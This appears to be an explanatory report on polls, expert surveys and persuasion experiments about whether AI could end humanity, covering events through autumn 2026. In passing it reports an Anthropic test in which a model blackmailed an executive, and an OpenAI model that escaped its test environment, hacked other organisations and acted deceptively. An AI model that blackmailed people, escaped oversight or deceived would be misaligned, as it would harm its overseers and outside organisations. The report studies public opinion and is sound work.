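One study seems to contradict all these polls. For *P(doom) versus AI optimism*, Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano recruited 402 Americans in June 2023 through Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay. Half talked to a chatbot (ChatGPT, Replika or Anima) for at least ten minutes before answering, and the rest went straight to the questions. According to Hedrih, most disagreed with statements such as "I worry that AI will take over the world". Agreement bias can't explain this, because it would have made people more likely to agree.

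The wording may explain part of the difference, because "I worry" describes how a person feels now, and someone can think AI may well be dangerous in 30 years without worrying about it today. The sample matters too. Guingrich and Graziano call it representative, but nobody in it was over 65 and most people were between 25 and 44. They found that people who were more comfortable with technology had more favourable views of AI, and people who earn money from online studies are probably more comfortable with technology than average. The study is good evidence that extreme fear was uncommon among people like the participants in mid-2023, but weak evidence about Americans in general in 2026.

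Pollsters can test the effect of wording by giving different versions of a question to random halves of a sample. Yahoo and YouGov did this in October 2025 with a question about demolishing the East Wing of the White House. Only one half read a quotation in which President Trump promised that the result would be more beautiful than ever. Approval was 26% in both halves, so it isn't safe to assume that every change of wording matters.

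In 2023, YouGov tested whether the introduction to a question affects how concerned people say they are that AI will end humanity. Its first poll had asked about a pause in AI development and mentioned "profound risks" before asking about extinction, which might have influenced the answers. YouGov then repeated the question without that introduction and listed AI with eight other possible causes. The results were almost identical, with 18% very concerned. This suggests that strong concern does not depend much on what comes just before the question, although the two polls had different samples. A more useful test now would randomly assign people to one of two wordings, "could potentially threaten" or "will cause".

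### Extinction compared with other worries

People who say that AI might destroy humanity often care more about its other effects. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, existential risk came last in the Seismic Foundation's research, after job losses and the effect on human relationships. The foundation works on AI safety and would presumably have preferred a different result, which makes the finding more believable.

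An earlier survey had a similar result. Reason reports that in 2022, around the time ChatGPT appeared, Tidio, which sells customer service chatbots, asked people which worries about AI were the least important. Of those asked, 52% chose AI taking over the world, and only 5% chose AI taking our jobs. At the time, the idea of a takeover came mostly from films.

A ranking has to put something last, even if people worry about everything on the list. In YouGov's March 2026 survey, people instead rated each concern separately, and the order was much the same. While 41% were concerned about technology ending the human race, 84% were concerned about its effect on misinformation, 83% about personal privacy, 79% about children's development and 76% about government surveillance. A parent may well think human extinction is possible but have no idea what she could do about it, whereas she sees what a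 phone does to her son every evening.

When a poll asks people to choose from a list, the other items also affect how many choose AI. In YouGov's August 2025 survey, 18% of Republicans and 12% of Democrats chose AI as one of the three most likely causes of extinction. In Politico's poll, however, Harris voters were more likely than Trump voters to see a risk. Democrats probably chose AI less often in YouGov's survey because 56% of them used one of their three choices on climate change, compared with 12% of Republicans. The six-point gap on AI may also be partly due to chance in a sample of this size.

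In The Argument's poll, only 6% of voters named AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter of voters thought AI was likely to cause extinction but left it out of their top two, and they made up more than nine in ten of those who expected extinction. Jain's headline says they "don't care", which is too strong, since someone who can't pay her rent may name prices and health care and still care a great deal about AI. Jain suggests that the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see its effects in their own lives.

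Some polls ask about a fixed list of worries that leaves out AI, so respondents can't choose it however worried they are. Gallup wrote such a list for its March 2026 poll, which measured 16 national worries. SmarterArticles argues that people can't really believe in extinction because AI wasn't on the list, but only an open-ended question could show that AI never occurred to them.

### Who answers, and how

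Public First and YouGov interview people online. YouGov chooses its respondents from a panel of volunteers, then weights their answers to match the population in age, race, education, past vote and other characteristics. In the August 2025 survey, the weights ranged from 0.052 to 5.115, so the answers of the person with the highest weight counted about 98 times as much as those of the person with the lowest. Weighting can correct for a sample with too few young men, but not for differences between young men who volunteer for surveys and those who don't. The published margin of error, 3.8 points in that survey, covers only random sampling error.

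Volunteer panels also attract some people who click through the questions for the reward. In YouGov's survey, 3% of adults chose a zombie apocalypse as a likely cause of human extinction, including 6% of those under 30. In a 2022 Pew experiment, 12% of under-30s in a volunteer sample said they were licensed to operate a nuclear submarine. Such careless answers have little effect on a figure like 63%, but they could make up a noticeable part of the 17% who called the end of humanity almost certain.

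Quinnipiac usually polls by telephone. For a May 2026 survey, live interviewers called randomly generated landline and mobile numbers (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026). This avoids relying on volunteers, though few people now answer calls from strangers. People on the phone also have fewer ways to avoid a question. Only about 2% gave no opinion on human survival, compared with about 15% in Politico's online poll. Among people who did give an opinion, 74% saw at least a moderate risk in Politico's poll and 74% were concerned in Quinnipiac's. The match is partly luck, since the questions were so different, but the ten-point gap between the headline numbers could come entirely from people who gave no opinion.

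A poll's sample can also be too unrepresentative to generalise from. After a Yale summit of chief executives in June 2023, newspapers reported that 42% of respondents thought AI could destroy humanity within five to ten years, but the poll had only 119 respondents, all of whom had chosen to attend the summit.

### People using AI, or AI acting alone?

Politico didn't specify how AI would end humanity, and neither did Quinnipiac in its main question, so the answers mix fear of misuse with fear of losing control. Quinnipiac also asked which concerned people more, and 52% said humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% said autonomous AI agents harming humanity. Another 12% had no opinion, and 2% volunteered that neither would happen.

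In mid-September, CBS News asked about the two dangers separately. Most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and an even larger share worried that people would use the models to do so. This suggests that many of Quinnipiac's 52% also worry about AI acting on its own, and chose misuse only because they had to pick one.

Misuse probably comes first because people have seen criminals and governments abuse earlier technologies, and some have received fake phone calls in a relative's voice. They have little experience of software that pursues its own aims. Harm to humanity also includes fraud and surveillance, not just extinction. The 33% is still a large share for a danger that ten years earlier was discussed mostly by specialists and film-makers, though the poll came soon after news of AI agents breaking into other organisations' computers.

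The result also makes it harder to compare polls with podcasts. About half of Americans lean towards the view that the danger comes from human misuse. The study of Lex Fridman's guests counted that view as optimistic, but few of these Americans would call themselves optimists.

### How AI researchers answer

The best-known survey of researchers dates from late 2023, when Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts, a research group in California, surveyed 2,778 people who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. They asked how likely it was that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 5%, so half gave that figure or less. The mean was about 16%, because some gave very high numbers.

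Wording affected the experts too. Grace and colleagues asked another random group about extinction or loss of power caused by humans being unable to control advanced AI, and the median rose to 10%. If both groups had reasoned consistently, the estimate would not have been higher for this question, since losing control is only one way AI could cause such a disaster. Mentioning a cause probably made the disaster easier to imagine. Depending on the version, between 38% and 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance, so a newspaper could report either that the typical researcher puts the risk at 5% or that up to half see at least a 10% chance of catastrophe.

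Only about 15% of the researchers whom Grace and colleagues invited took part, and those with strong views may have been more willing to respond. AI has also improved greatly since 2023, which could have moved the estimates in either direction. Severin Field's 2025 survey covered only 111 experts and mainly measured their agreement with statements. In it, 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. That is close to Quinnipiac's 73% for the public, but neither figure measures how likely people think a catastrophe is.

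The 63% figure is a share of people and the 5% figure is a probability, so the gap between them doesn't show that the public is far more pessimistic than researchers. A researcher who gave 5% could reasonably have told Politico that the risk was significant, moderate or very small. A fair comparison would require asking both groups for a probability, although many people find it hard to put a number on small probabilities and often say 50% when they mean that they have no idea.

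Some researchers give estimates much higher than the median. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic said in September 2026 that there was a more than 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity within a decade, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. This is one person's estimate, and he works on this problem. It also covers fewer outcomes than the 2023 survey question, which set no deadline and included outcomes in which people survive but are left powerless. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported in April that most AI experts see no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to the whole species. An expert could agree with that and still have answered 5% in 2023, because the survey question was not limited to imminent dangers.

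## Does hearing about AI risk change people's minds?

Warnings about AI make some people more worried, at least for an hour or so. Most people don't change their answers, and those who do are often new to the subject. When people also hear the opposing argument, their opinions may not change, or they may even become less worried.

Polls can't show whether hearing about AI risk changes people's minds. Concern about AI jumped in 2023, for example, but people were trying chatbots and hearing warnings in the same months. In an experiment, researchers choose at random who sees a warning, so a later difference between the groups probably comes from the warning. Other researchers question the same people before and after a message, which is easier to organise, but people may change their answers for other reasons, such as wanting to please the researcher.

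### Five headlines about extinction

For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), the Zurich political scientists Hoes and Gilardi ran three online experiments with 10,800 people. They recruited participants through Prolific, which pays people to take part in studies, balanced the samples for ideology and gender, and let nobody take part twice. They tested 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

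One group read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to human survival. A second group read five about AI's present harms, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the writing quality would be the same across topics.

Participants then rated how likely AI was to cause various outcomes, or how capable it was of causing them. On a scale from 1 to 5, people who had read about extinction rated AI's capability to cause a catastrophe 0.28 points higher than the control group did in February, and 0.25 points higher in June. A rise of 0.25 is equivalent to one reader in four moving up one step. In June the researchers also used a scale from 1 to 10, on which the rise was 0.31 points, but this was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests.

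The question behind these figures is loose, because AI might be capable of something that it will never do. Hoes and Gilardi noticed this after the February experiment and added separate questions about how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be. The headlines still had their clearest effect on answers to the original question.

People thought extinction was less likely than present harms, which fits the polls. But they rated the impact of extinction, if it happened, about the same as the impact of present harms. This is puzzling, because hardly anyone can believe that the end of humanity would matter no more than biased software. Perhaps both kinds of harm scored so high that the scale left no room to tell them apart, or perhaps people who thought extinction far-fetched didn't take the question literally.

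### Seven pages of warnings

A longer text can have a larger effect. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) mainly studied whether describing AI in human terms changes what readers think of it. Between January and May 2026, they gave 815 Americans without computer science training seven or eight pages to read and questioned them before and after.

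In four groups, 718 people read neutral explanations of language models or of recommendation systems, the software that suggests what to watch or buy next. Half got human-like wording, for instance that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do". The other half read that nobody fully understands the mechanisms behind the models. The evidence favoured the wording having no effect on 12 of 13 measures and was unclear on the other.

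The remaining 97 people read a packet of warnings, with excerpts from a Center for AI Safety paper on catastrophic risks, a New York Times article about Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google, and Anthropic's report on the test in which its model blackmailed an executive. Hou and colleagues included this group to check whether a single session could change anyone's views.

The warnings changed readers' views. On five-point scales, their average rating of AI's effect on society fell from 2.25 to 1.85, and their confidence that testing can make AI safe fell from 2.17 to 1.85. Among people given neutral packets, the ratings rose by 0.05 to 0.13 points on society and 0.13 to 0.27 on testing. Compared with those groups, the warnings lowered both ratings by about half a point, a bigger shift than the headlines produced, although the questions were different.

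The fall in confidence is hard to interpret because the researchers asked different questions about testing before and after. Beforehand they asked, for example, whether testing could stop someone from hacking an AI system, and afterwards whether it could prevent unexpected outcomes. People might find it harder to say yes to the later questions. But all five groups answered the same two sets of questions, so the comparison between groups is more reliable than the measured fall.

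Changing the questions may also have hidden an effect on fear of losing control. Before reading, people judged fairly mild statements, such as that humans may rely too much on AI. Afterwards they judged stronger ones, such as that humans may be unable to turn off advanced AI. Agreement fell by between 0.29 and 0.75 in the four neutral groups. Among people who read the warnings, it fell by only 0.14, from 3.21 to 3.07, which is no clear change. So the warnings may have raised this fear a little, but Hou and colleagues did not test this difference between the groups.

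The packet probably didn't change readers' views on whether users or developers are responsible when AI does harm, or on whether AI will replace human workers.

The sample was small, at 97 people, and leaned young and Democratic. The researchers also dropped anyone who got fewer than seven out of nine comprehension questions right, so the remaining readers paid far closer attention than someone half listening to a podcast.

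### An evening at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares of MIRI spoke at Harvard about his and Yudkowsky's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports how the audience's opinions changed. Soares talked for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised objections. One was that language models learn from human writing and so may understand human goals better than earlier systems would have. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

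About 180 people came, and 89 of them answered an anonymous survey before and after. They estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, assuming that companies carried on largely unimpeded. The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same answer twice, 29 went up and six went down. The median moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, but this exaggerates the change because people had to choose from wide ranges, and a few people crossing a boundary can shift the median by 20 points.

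How much people's views changed depended on how much they said they already knew. The table omits one person, who had heard nothing about the subject.

| Earlier knowledge of the arguments | People | Went up | Stayed the same | Went down | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 |
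| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 |

The newcomers started out no less worried than the others, so they weren't just catching up. They were probably hearing the arguments for the first time, while the experts had heard them before and had made up their minds. But there were only ten self-described experts, and just two of them changed their views. Kestin and Soares also asked about earlier knowledge only after the event, when an hour of unfamiliar arguments might have made people feel they had known less than they thought.

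The newcomers also became more confident in their estimates, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.3 for the whole group. An hour is little time to form a confident view on the odds of human extinction, especially when the main speaker is arguing for one answer.

AI experts were just as hard to persuade in Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). After reading short texts on AI safety, they became slightly more concerned, but the change could have been due to chance. They liked an excerpt by Stuart Russell best.

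The Harvard results have several weaknesses. Soares was both the speaker and an author of the study, and he leads an organisation that campaigns on the issue. The study had no comparison group at a different talk. Forty people answered only the first survey, and some of them may have left early because the talk didn't impress them. Some attendees may have felt expected to give a higher number, though the survey's anonymity would have reduced that pressure.

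The audience had also chosen to attend a talk with "everyone dies" in the title. Before the talk, its average estimate was about three times the 16% that AI researchers gave in a 2023 survey, although that survey did not ask them to assume that companies would go unimpeded. Of the audience, 93% already agreed with the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. People who attend such a talk may be easier to persuade than the public, because they are interested, or harder, because many of them already agree.

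### When someone argues back

Most podcast guests talk for hours without an opponent, so it matters whether a warning still persuades people after they hear a good counterargument. For *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* (2024), AI Impacts asked roughly 570 Americans for their p(doom), showed each person one short argument for AI risk, and asked again.

In the first round, each argument came with counterarguments. Of 40 people, 21 lowered their estimate of the risk, seven raised it and 12 kept it the same. AI Impacts then removed the counterarguments and ran the main survey with 500 people. In that survey, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% kept it the same, and the average estimate rose by about 1.3 percentage points. Short counterarguments were apparently enough to turn a small rise into a fall, though 40 people is a very small sample.

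AI Impacts also included a decoy, which it introduced as an argument that AI might threaten humanity but which said only that AI might contribute a lot to making music. People found it more compelling than most of the real arguments. It did poorly at raising estimates, but roughly three of the real arguments did about as badly. If people can find a paragraph about music compelling as an argument about extinction, some of the movement in surveys like this must be noise. The answer format added more noise, since people who used a slider changed their answers more often than people who typed a number or pressed a button, probably because few of them could find the same spot on the slider again.

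The argument from expert opinion did worst. It included the experts' estimate of around a 5% chance of extinction, but half of the participants had already put the chance at 11% or more. A commenter on the results suggested that the expert figure may have led some of them to lower their estimates, in which case the argument reassured people it was meant to alarm.

The motion at a debate in Toronto on 22 June 2023 was that "AI research and development poses an existential threat". Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark, the physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, argued for it. Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued against. Before the debate, 67% of the audience agreed and 92% said they might change their minds, according to von Wendt (2023), in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*. Afterwards, 64% agreed, a three-point swing that Munk Debates' *Artificial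 Intelligence Debate* (2023) records as a win for LeCun and Mitchell.

The win means very little, because the voting system broke down at the end and the organisers collected the final votes by email. Nobody has said how many people replied. The video of the debate shows a provisional result of 61%, not 64%. Von Wendt counted raised hands among the people seated behind the stage and found almost a tie. He sided with Bengio and Tegmark and had expected them to win easily, which makes his doubts about their performance more believable. He suspects that LeCun benefited from seeming moderate beside Mitchell, who dismissed the danger altogether.

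A notice from Munk Debates (2023) says that only 3% of the audience changed their opinions, but the votes show only a net shift of three points. The shift would have been the same if 10% had moved towards the motion and 13% away from it. To count how many people changed their minds, the organisers would have needed to match each person's two votes, as Kestin and Soares did.

Even so, the audience shifted strikingly little after hearing both sides, given that almost everyone in it was willing to change their mind. Soares faced objections at Harvard too, but he was the only guest and could answer each of them. That is closer to a podcast interview, and it's plausible that listeners move further when they hear one guest at a time than when they hear both together.

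### Which messages work

Asking people whether a message changed their minds can easily overstate its effect. Noah C. Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, had people spend about three minutes on educational material about catastrophic risks. Afterwards, 79% said they were more concerned and 80% more in favour of federal regulation. In the Harvard and AI Impacts surveys, which compared answers from before and after, only 33% and 20% raised their estimates. Some of Wilson's participants may have felt more worried without thinking the danger any more likely, and others were probably being polite.

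*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025, with three messages on each of six themes. Two of the four researchers work at the Seismic Foundation. Each participant saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction ranked in the middle, and those about extinction ranked last. Only people aged 18 to 24 ranked extinction higher, at fourth of the six themes.

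Trippenbach and colleagues offer three explanations from psychology: people avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate how fast exponential growth adds up, and engage most with things that touch their own lives. These are plausible, but the researchers didn't test them. They also measured which messages people preferred, not which ones changed their minds. A mother may find a message about children the most compelling because she already agrees with it, and she might still learn something new from a message about extinction that appeals to her less.

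Search data is better evidence because it shows what people did. Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low after the pause letter, the extinction statement and the Bletchley summit. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until late August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots.

*The Day After*, a 1983 American television film about nuclear war, is an awkward case for them because they count it among the films that affected public opinion, yet it concerned an almost unimaginable disaster. They answer that viewers had seen photographs of Hiroshima, and many remembered the bombing of cities in the Second World War. There are no such photographs of a disaster caused by AI.

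Focus groups in the summer of 2026 support this explanation, because participants became more worried about future AI after hearing about something that had already happened. Engagious, a consultancy, played messages to groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened (*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests*, 2026). The July script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which liberals found fairly convincing and conservatives did not.

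For the August groups, Engagious replaced the three men with an account of the Hugging Face incident, in which an OpenAI model escaped from its closed test environment, hacked other organisations and acted deceptively. Most participants hadn't heard of it, and many were horrified. Dangers that had sounded like fearmongering in July now seemed plausible. Participants started to mention *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *Terminator*, though the new script had already brought up Hollywood.

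Engagious gives no figures, and it changed other parts of the script between the two rounds, so the incident may not explain all of the improvement. The consultancy was also looking for a message that would build support for regulation. Still, its finding fits the AI Impacts result, where expert opinion was the weakest argument. Appeals to authority may work badly on people who distrust the authority, such as those who suspect the heads of AI companies of hype.

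Hopeful messages fared worse. Engagious also tested a script that promised enormous improvements in health, lifespans, food production and the economy, and participants didn't believe many of the claims. They doubted that AI would solve the energy problem it creates, and they didn't see it as an endlessly patient tutor for children. Americans expect AI to help medical research, so participants may have been doubting the scale of the promises. A podcast guest who predicts a cure for every disease within a decade could be less persuasive than one who describes a single drug.

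### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

The distraction hypothesis is the claim that talk of human extinction from AI draws concern away from present harms. The editors of Nature made this case in a June 2023 editorial that called for less talk of "tomorrow's AI doomsday". Price quotes them as likening such talk to a magician's sleight of hand and arguing that the image of an all-powerful machine helps technology firms by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulation. Alex Hanna and Emily Bender argued in Scientific American that year that AI's real harms deserved the attention going to hype about the end of humanity. Mitchell made much the same argument to the Toronto audience.

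The argument has some merit. Newspapers have limited space and legislatures have limited time, and extinction makes a better headline than a wrongly refused loan. A company may also prefer to discuss rules for machines that don't exist yet, because rules against biased hiring software would affect products it sells now.

Price replies that people can care about both dangers, and that any sensible regulation has to deal with both. The two are connected, because choices made now may limit what anyone can do later. He accepts that time and money are limited, but thinks this is a reason for specialists in the two areas to work together.

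Under Price's rule that the worst disasters deserve attention even when they are unlikely, critics who want the subject dropped also bear the heavier burden of proof. He compares Nature's editors to the managers responsible for the space shuttle Challenger. The night before its launch in January 1986, engineers warned that freezing weather could make the rubber seals in its booster rockets fail. The managers overruled them, and seven astronauts died. Price admits the comparison is imperfect, because those engineers had designed the rocket parts that worried them, while nobody has yet built the kind of AI that could threaten humanity.

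Price's argument is about what people should do, while Hoes and Gilardi designed their experiments to test whether warnings of extinction reduce concern about present harms. The table shows the difference in how people rated present harms after reading the extinction headlines, compared with people who had read nothing. The last column gives the probability of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect, adjusted for the number of tests.

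| Question about present harms | Experiment | Scale | Difference | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can AI cause them? | February 2024 | 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| Can AI cause them? | June 2024 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Can AI cause them? | June 2024 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| How likely are they within ten years? | May 2024 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| How likely are they within ten years? | June 2024 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
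| How significant would their impact be? | May 2024 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| How significant would their impact be? | June 2024 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Six of the seven differences are positive, whereas they should be negative if extinction headlines distracted people from present harms. Only the February difference is clearly more than chance. In that experiment, reading about extinction made people slightly more inclined to think that AI could also cause present harms.

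The exception is the drop of 0.42 points in May. Researchers usually treat a p-value below 0.05 as evidence of an effect, and this result was well below that before adjustment. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted their p-values because they had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests a few are likely to pass by chance. The adjusted p-value is 0.051, just above the threshold. It would be a mistake to treat that as proof of no effect when 0.049 would have counted as evidence of one.

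The June experiment is therefore the better guide. It had more participants, used the same question and showed a small rise instead of a drop. The simple average of the two results is a fall of about 0.15 points on a scale from 1 to 10, which would hardly matter even if it were real. However, half of the participants in May were British and each person rated one statement about present harms, while in June everyone was American and rated all the statements. So the headlines could have distracted British readers, but chance is a simpler explanation.

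Hoes and Gilardi reasonably conclude that they found no consistent evidence of distraction. But their experiments can't establish the stronger claim in their title, that extinction narratives "do not distract". The critics are mostly worried about editors, legislators and funders, who have to choose between subjects, while a person filling in a survey can rate both dangers highly. Rankings are a better test because they force a choice. Some of the experiments included them, and Hoes and Gilardi report that present harms remained the top priorities even for people who had read about extinction.

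Government actions in 2023 don't settle the matter either. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued five months after the extinction statement, covered fraud, discrimination, privacy and job losses as well as safety tests for powerful models. At the Bletchley summit a few days later, most discussions of risk concerned catastrophes, though an international summit is a natural place to discuss dangers that cross borders. A fair test would need to show what legislators would have done if nobody had mentioned extinction, which we can't observe.

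Some campaigners have reversed the hypothesis. Trippenbach and colleagues want people who fear extinction to talk about jobs and children, because public anger about those issues could lead to rules that also reduce the risk of extinction. Engagious' most successful script similarly began with jobs, data centres and harm to children, and raised catastrophe only after the Hugging Face story. In the July groups, people supported all six policies, including a "kill switch" for AI and mandatory reporting of dangerous incidents, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. For policies like these, it may not matter much which fear persuades people, but it would matter for a ban on superintelligence, which does little for people who have already lost their jobs to chatbots.

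### What a single session can show about years of listening

Podcast listeners hear about AI over months or years, from hosts they chose and often like. Hoes and Gilardi, Hou and colleagues, and Kestin and Soares measured opinion within minutes or hours of one session. Their results show that a warning can change some answers, and roughly whose answers change, but not whether the change lasts.

Hearing about AI risk may not change people's minds for long. In September 2020 the political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla paid regular Fox News viewers to watch CNN instead for a month. Some of the viewers' beliefs and attitudes changed, but most of the change had faded two months later, after they returned to their old habits. A month of television is far more exposure than five headlines. Podcast listeners usually keep listening, however, so each new episode may renew an effect that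 would otherwise fade.

Repetition probably adds less to people's worry each time. At Harvard, people who knew a little moved by 12 points and people who knew a great deal moved by 3. If listeners behave the same way, the first long interview about extinction adds much more to their worry than the tenth. But later interviews could still change how much the subject matters to them. Someone whose estimate stays at 20% for three years may go from having no interest in AI policy to choosing a candidate because of it, and a survey of her estimate alone would miss that change.

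Researchers can't learn much by comparing regular listeners with everyone else, because worried people are more likely to choose programmes about AI risk. The Harvard audience shows how large that difference can be before anyone speaks. Experiments solve this problem because researchers decide who hears what, but they also remove the host whom listeners trust. A stranger's text on a paid survey site may persuade people less than a host they know.

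A better experiment would recruit people who don't follow the subject and pay half of them, chosen at random, to listen to one long interview about AI risk every week for three months. The others would hear interviews of the same length about something else. Both groups would answer the same questions about extinction, present harms and whom they would vote for at the start, at the end and six months later. A third group could hear LeCun and Yampolskiy in alternate weeks. If that group ended up no more worried than people who heard nothing about AI, that would suggest the choice of guests matters more than the number of hours.

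## Did the warnings of September 2026 change opinion, votes or behaviour?

In September 2026, people inside the AI industry warned that the technology could kill everyone. Most Americans said they had followed the news, but opinion hardly moved. On the general questions that pollsters asked both before and after the warnings, answers changed by three points or less, and not always towards more worry. Large majorities wanted slower or more careful development, but similar majorities had wanted that for more than a year. In the midterm elections that November, voters cared far more about the economy than about AI, which probably decided only some local contests, mostly over data centres.

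### The warnings and the response

On 3 September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced legislation to ban superintelligence and pause the development of the most advanced AI, with penalties modelled on those for illegal work on nuclear weapons. Five days later Jacob Coxon, who had helped train models at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic. He wrote on X that the two companies were "gambling with our lives", according to SmarterArticles, which gives most of the dates in this sequence.

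On 9 September Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, publicly agreed with Coxon. (Alignment means getting AI systems to do what people intend.) He put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He said Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. Hubinger still worked at Anthropic, so he was harder to suspect of holding a grudge than a departing employee would be.

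On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he argued for slowing how fast AI gains new abilities. Sam Altman said OpenAI would match Anthropic's first commitment. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis approved of the direction. On the same day Coxon told the BBC that some of his former colleagues had looked at buying rural property.

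When reporters asked President Trump on 11 September whether he was concerned about extinction, he said he was not, and that he worried about what would happen "if we don't win AI". He soon called the fears a hoax. The Straits Times reported that others on both left and right, including Sanders and Steve Bannon, wanted the government to act.

On 28 September Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved a new model after internal safety tests. The next day Trump met AI executives at the White House and said they had signed a "constitution" to police themselves, according to ABC News. CNA's *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously* describes it as a set of voluntary safety principles. Six developers made commitments that include working with independent auditors, but the agreement states no consequences for companies that don't comply.

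### How many people noticed?

Reuters and Ipsos polled 1,277 adults from 17 to 20 September, and 69% said they had followed the news, then less than two weeks old, that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown and more oversight. But people tend to overstate how closely they follow the news, and someone who had only seen a headline could honestly have said yes. Internet searches are a firmer measure of attention, and searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low after the warnings of 2023.

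September's coverage also included sceptics. On 9 September The Guardian considered how seriously to take the warnings and quoted Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute, who said that *Terminator* scenarios distract from real issues. People who followed the story therefore had a good chance of hearing an opposing view, from an academic or from the president. In experiments, a warning loses much of its effect when someone argues against it.

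### Opinion before and after

The table compares poll answers from before and after the warnings. Each of the first four rows uses one pollster's question, and the last compares two pollsters who asked nearly the same question.

| Opinion | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AI is having a negative effect on society (Reuters and Ipsos) | 36%, August 2026 | 39%, 17–20 September |
| AI will do more harm than good in my daily life (Quinnipiac) | 55%, March 2026 | 53%, 24–27 September |
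| AI could get out of control and risk the future of humankind (Reuters and Ipsos, voters) | about the same, August 2025 | 62%, 30 September–5 October |
| The government should not use AI to choose targets for military strikes (Reuters and Ipsos, voters) | 49%, August 2025 | 57%, 30 September–5 October |
| AI is developing too fast (YouGov, then AP-NORC) | 65%, 29 May–1 June 2026 | 64%, published 8 October |

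The Straits Times reported that the new figure of 39%, up from 36%, was the highest since Reuters and Ipsos began asking the question in March. This is less significant than it sounds, because one poll in any series has to be the highest and a three-point rise could easily be due to chance.

The September poll has a margin of error of 3 points, so the true share was probably between 36% and 42%. If the August poll had the same margin, the margin for the change between the two is about 4.2 points (the square root of the sum of their squared margins), and the true change could have been anything from a fall of one point to a rise of seven.

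The same calculation applies to Quinnipiac's result. Its March poll of 1,397 adults had a margin of error of 3.3 points (Birnbaum, 2026, *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm*), and the September sample was slightly smaller. The polls showed a fall from 55% to 53%, but the true change could be anything from a fall of about seven points to a rise of about three.

So opinion may have become a little more negative in September, but a jump like the one in 2023, when concern in Pew's surveys rose 14 points in eight months, is very unlikely. Even if the rise in the Reuters and Ipsos poll is real and came entirely from people who had followed the news, only about four in every 100 of them changed their answer on balance. Many more could have done so, since half of the sample did not say AI was either good or bad for society.

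The August poll is also an imperfect baseline, because news of OpenAI's escaped agents over the summer may already have alarmed some people before Coxon resigned. Quinnipiac's baseline avoids this problem because it dates from March, and Quinnipiac found no rise since then. In the year before March, the share expecting more harm than good rose by 11 points without any single event as dramatic as the warnings.

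The question about AI getting out of control is the closest match to what Coxon and Hubinger said. Reuters and Ipsos asked it of about 3,500 voters in the week after the White House meeting, and 62% agreed, roughly the same share as 13 months earlier. Perhaps many Americans already believed what the researchers told them, in which case the warnings might have made the subject matter more to them without changing their opinion.

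Opposition to AI choosing military targets did rise by eight points, which is too much to be due to chance. But the earlier poll was taken in August 2025, over a year before the warnings. Newsmax's *71% Fear AI Will Permanently Take Workers' Jobs* (2025) reports that in that poll 48% of all adults were opposed, 24% were in favour and 28% were unsure. By March 2026, a slight majority of adults told Quinnipiac that they were opposed. By then, news had come out that the Pentagon had used Anthropic's technology in operations in Venezuela and Iran. Most of the rise therefore probably happened before September and had more to do with real wars than with predictions about superintelligence.

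### Is AI moving too fast?

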